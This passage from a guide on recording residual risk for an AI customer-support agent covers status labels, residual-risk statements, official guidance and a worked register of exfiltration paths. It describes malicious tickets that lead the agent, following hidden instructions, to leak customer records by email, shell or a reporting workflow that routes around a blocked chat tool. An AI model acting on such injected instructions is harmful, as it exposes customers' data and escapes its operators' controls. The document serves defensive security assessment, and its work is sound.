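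NTIA describes a VEX as "an assertion about the status of a vulnerability in specific products". A supplier can therefore publish "fixed" without showing the reader a test. But the practice of attaching a reason to a status is worth copying. If the status is "Blocked: the chat service refuses this credential" rather than just "Blocked", the next tester knows what to check.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud is a closer match because it deals with paths directly. Users can filter its list of attack paths by whether remediation is resolved, in progress or pending. These labels describe the repair work, so "pending" suggests that someone still has to make the change. A path that is pending retest has already been changed, but there is no evidence yet that the change worked. A company that uses both systems should write out "pending retest" in full, or a manager may assume that nobody has restricted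 the shell yet.

Microsoft also divides its advice for each path into two lists. One contains recommendations that mitigate the path, and the other contains additional recommendations that reduce the risk of exploitation but leave the path in place, even if a team completes them all. This distinction is close to the one between blocked and reduced.

Security auditors who return to check a client's repairs commonly mark each finding as resolved, partially resolved or unresolved, and some use "undetermined" for findings they couldn't assess. These labels are the closest to what an agent's operator needs, because someone other than the client has checked the repair. However, "partially resolved" doesn't indicate how much risk remains. Auditors also normally review one fixed version of the code, whereas an agent's permissions may change the next day and make the label outdated. The operator can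 still use these labels if each one includes the configuration tested and an expiry date.

### What a residual-risk statement contains

A status is one word in a longer record. A complete statement has eleven parts, filled in here for the support agent's email paths:

| Part | Entry for the email paths |
|---|---|
| Effect | A customer record or internal file reaches someone outside the company |
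| Path | Ticket or shared document, then agent, then customer records or shared drive, then email |
| Change | Approval gate on every outgoing email since 21 September |
| Status | Reduced |
| Evidence, date and configuration | Mail service refused an unapproved email (24 September); 60 malicious tickets (25 September); 40 seeded requests (28 September to 9 October); the model, policy and approval-screen versions in use |
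| Remaining likelihood | About 4.5% per malicious ticket, with a cautious upper bound of 13% |
| Worst completed effect | One approved email with as many records as the agent can attach |
| Reviews still required, and by whom | A support reviewer decides on each email; the security team repeats the 60 tickets by 20 October |
| Owner who accepts the risk | Head of customer support |
| Expiry | 9 January |
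| Retest triggers | A new model, harness, reviewer team or approval screen; a heavier workload; a new action in the mail connector; any reported leak |

The tester repeats the 60 tickets because restricting one path can make earlier measurements of another out of date. The shell still had an open connection when the tester measured how often the agent asked to send a record by email. Now that the shell has less access, an agent following hidden instructions may turn to email more often. The approval gate hasn't changed, so the paths remain reduced, but the 4.5% may be too low.

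The likelihood needs a unit, because "4.5%" could mean per ticket, per month or per customer, and these are very different risks. If nobody has measured how reliable the reviewers are, the accurate entry is "not measured". The path can still be marked "reduced", because a tester has shown that every email waits for a decision, but the company doesn't know how much the risk has fallen.

The report should describe the worst completed effect in terms of harm, because an action can be easy to reverse even when its consequences are not. In an IMDA case study, the company Dayos built an agent to handle its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, scored as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent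 handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos does not use the agent for production deployments, security changes or permission modifications.

The three questions are good, but calling a password reset "fully reversible" overstates how much can be undone. If the agent resets a password for an attacker, an engineer can reset it again, but the attacker will still have read whatever was in the account during the days before the audit.

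The owner should be a named person with the authority to switch the agent off. A tester can measure the risk but usually can't decide that the company should accept it. In another of IMDA's cases, the consultancy PwC Singapore gives this responsibility to a "use case owner", while a separate risk team advises on controls. Accepting a risk shouldn't change its status. The email paths should still be listed as "reduced" after the head of customer support signs, and they should stay visible on the register.

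An owner can also accept a pending path for a short time, for example to keep the agent running until a test on Friday. The owner should then sign for the risk as it was before the change, since nobody has yet shown that the change reduced it.

### What official texts ask for

NIST defines residual risk as the risk that remains after security measures have been applied. IMDA defines it almost identically and adds that some risk will always remain, partly because agents are developing so quickly. It asks each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable enough to accept, and lists factors to consider without setting a threshold. At least three of these factors apply to the support agent. Its access to sensitive data and ability to take irreversible actions increase the impact, and its exposure to outside systems increases the likelihood.

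Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk AI system to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. A customer-support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act. Assessing risk at both levels is still useful, because a company could accept each of sixteen paths separately without noticing that together they give an attacker sixteen chances.

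The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is stricter about what agents should do, and tells organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that opens customer records and writes to outsiders does not easily fit that description, even with an approval gate. A company that follows the guidance literally would remove the agent's access to customer records and would not have to decide whether a 4.5% leak rate is acceptable, but the agent could then answer only general questions.

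For organisations that go ahead, the guidance covers several parts of the statement. It says that policies should define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, and that risk assessments should rate each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The guidance also says that an owner should fully understand and accept the risks of every component in a system, which is difficult for a path that nobody has retested.

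The Australian Signals Directorate also says that small changes in wording can change the results of existing agent security evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly capture real conditions. It concludes that reliable validation is nearly impossible while these gaps remain. This is a strong objection to relying on attack runs, since a differently worded ticket might have succeeded, but a much weaker objection to relying on a service's refusal of a direct request. Listing the two kinds of evidence separately in the statement lets the owner weigh each appropriately.

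### The support agent's register

The register below is dated 13 October, one day after the company restricted the shell's network access. It assumes the agent still has access to the shared drive.

| Route | Paths | Status | Evidence | Remaining likelihood | Worst completed effect | Next step and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tool | 4 | Blocked | Service refused the agent's credential on 24 September and in today's hourly probes; 60 clean attack runs | None through this credential while the refusal holds | None by this route | Full retest by 9 January; security team |
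| Email | 4 | Reduced | Gate test, 60 malicious tickets, 40 seeded requests | About 4.5% per malicious ticket, perhaps 13% | One approved email with many records | Repeat the 60 tickets by 20 October; head of customer support |
| Shell | 4 | Pending retest | None since the restriction on 12 October | Unknown; treat as before the change | Every record the agent can read | Collect the rule, try outside addresses and repeat the attacks by 16 October; network team |
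| Reporting workflow to chat | 4 | Open | Planted record arrived on 13 October | Not measured | Every record the agent can read | Stop the agent from starting the workflow today, then retest; head of customer support |

Of the twelve paths the company first listed, four are blocked, four are reduced and four are pending retest. The workflow adds four paths that the original list missed. The company has good reason to act on the workflow first, because it is the only route by which a tester has seen a record leave under the present configuration, and no reviewer is in place to stop it.

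It could also switch the shell off until Friday. If the support agent rarely needs the shell, this would disrupt little work and remove the uncertainty sooner than a test would. Once a tester had confirmed that the agent could no longer run commands, the register would show the shell paths as blocked, with a note that the status ends when someone switches the shell back on.

Somebody will eventually have to summarise this table for people who won't read it. A poor summary would be: "The disclosure risk has been fixed." It treats sixteen paths as one risk and gives no date, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the agent can no longer leak a record. An accurate version is longer:

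"On 13 October, the support agent could not post to the external chat with its own account. It can still email customer records if a reviewer approves. We estimate that this would happen for about one malicious ticket in 22, and possibly as many as one in eight. We restricted the shell's network access yesterday but have not tested the restriction. The agent can still reach the chat by starting a reporting workflow, and we are closing that route today."

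The longer version will worry readers more, and it lets them decide whether the agent should keep running until the shell test, or ask why the workflow wasn't on the first list. If the writer has room for only one sentence, it should cover the open and pending routes: "Customer records can still leave through a reporting workflow, and we have not yet tested the new limit on the shell."

### Why one score hides the untested paths

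Companies often reduce a register to a single number. Suppose this company scores each path from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. Before the changes, all twelve listed paths score 8. Afterwards, the chat paths score 0 and the email paths score 3. Nobody has tested the shell, but the network team expects its rule to work, so the shell paths score 1.

| How the company calculates the average | Score |
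|---|---|
| Twelve paths, before the changes | 8.0 |
| Twelve paths, assuming that the shell rule works | 1.3 |
| Eight tested paths only | 1.5 |
| Twelve paths, if the shell rule turns out not to work | 3.7 |
| Sixteen paths with the workflow at 8, assuming that the shell rule works | 3.0 |

The 1.3 depends partly on a guess about the untested third of the paths, although it looks like a measured improvement. Excluding those paths gives 1.5, which looks just as reassuring. Readers can't see from either number that one failed network rule would nearly triple the score.

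Averaging scores across paths is also wrong because an attacker can choose which path to use. Eleven closed paths don't compensate for one that works every time. The highest score would be a better summary, but it can't be given a meaningful value when the worst path may be untested.

Managers need a short summary because someone responsible for 50 agents can't read 50 registers. A ranking helps them decide where to start, which is why Microsoft sorts attack paths by risk level. The company could instead give them the number of paths with each status: "4 blocked, 4 reduced, 4 pending, 4 open". This fits on one line of a dashboard and keeps the pending paths visible.

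A team can raise the proportion of blocked paths by listing many trivial ones and closing them. Alongside the counts, the report should therefore state the worst effect still possible, which for the support agent is the loss of every record it can read.

### Words or numbers

The remaining likelihood can be a word such as "low" or a number such as 4.5%. A word is better when there is little evidence. The 4.5% comes from two small samples that the company's own tester chose, but the decimal point can make it look like a measurement of conditions outside the tests. A word is also easier to remember, and it lets an experienced reviewer account for things the tests didn't measure, such as how easily a stranger could find out that the agent exists.

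People disagree about what words like "low" mean. One manager may take "low" to mean one leak in a hundred tickets, and another one leak in ten thousand. A rating of "low" can also leave out the period it covers. If the company expects one malicious ticket a month, the estimate of 4.5% per ticket implies that the chance of at least one leak over a quarter is 1 − 0.955³, or about 13%. With the cautious bound of 13% per ticket, the quarterly chance is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34%. A manager might call 4.5% "low" and 34% "high", although both describe the same email route.

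Changes in a verbal rating are especially hard to interpret. If a developer rates the risk from one model as "very low" and the risk from its successor as "low", the new model may be more dangerous, the developer may have found better evidence about a risk that was always there, or whoever wrote the second report may be more cautious. Readers couldn't tell which explanation was right from the numbers alone, but if the rating went from "under 1%, based on 300 runs" to "under 5%, based on 60 runs", they could at least see that the second test was smaller.

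A later test can also show that a numerical estimate was wrong. If the company estimates 4.5% and the agent then leaks 12 records in 60 test tickets, or 20%, the estimate was far too low and the tester has to find out why. Someone who had written "low" could say after the same result that they meant roughly 20%.

For the support agent, numbers are better wherever a test has produced one, as long as the register gives the unit, the range and the attacks the tester used. The entry for the shell should stay "unknown", because any figure would be invented and "low" would be a guess that readers could mistake for a finding. If the company wants words for its summaries, it can define them in advance. For example, "low" could mean less than a 1% chance of a leak in a quarter. The email route isn't low by that definition, so the head of customer support would have to accept the higher rating by name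 or pay for a stronger control.
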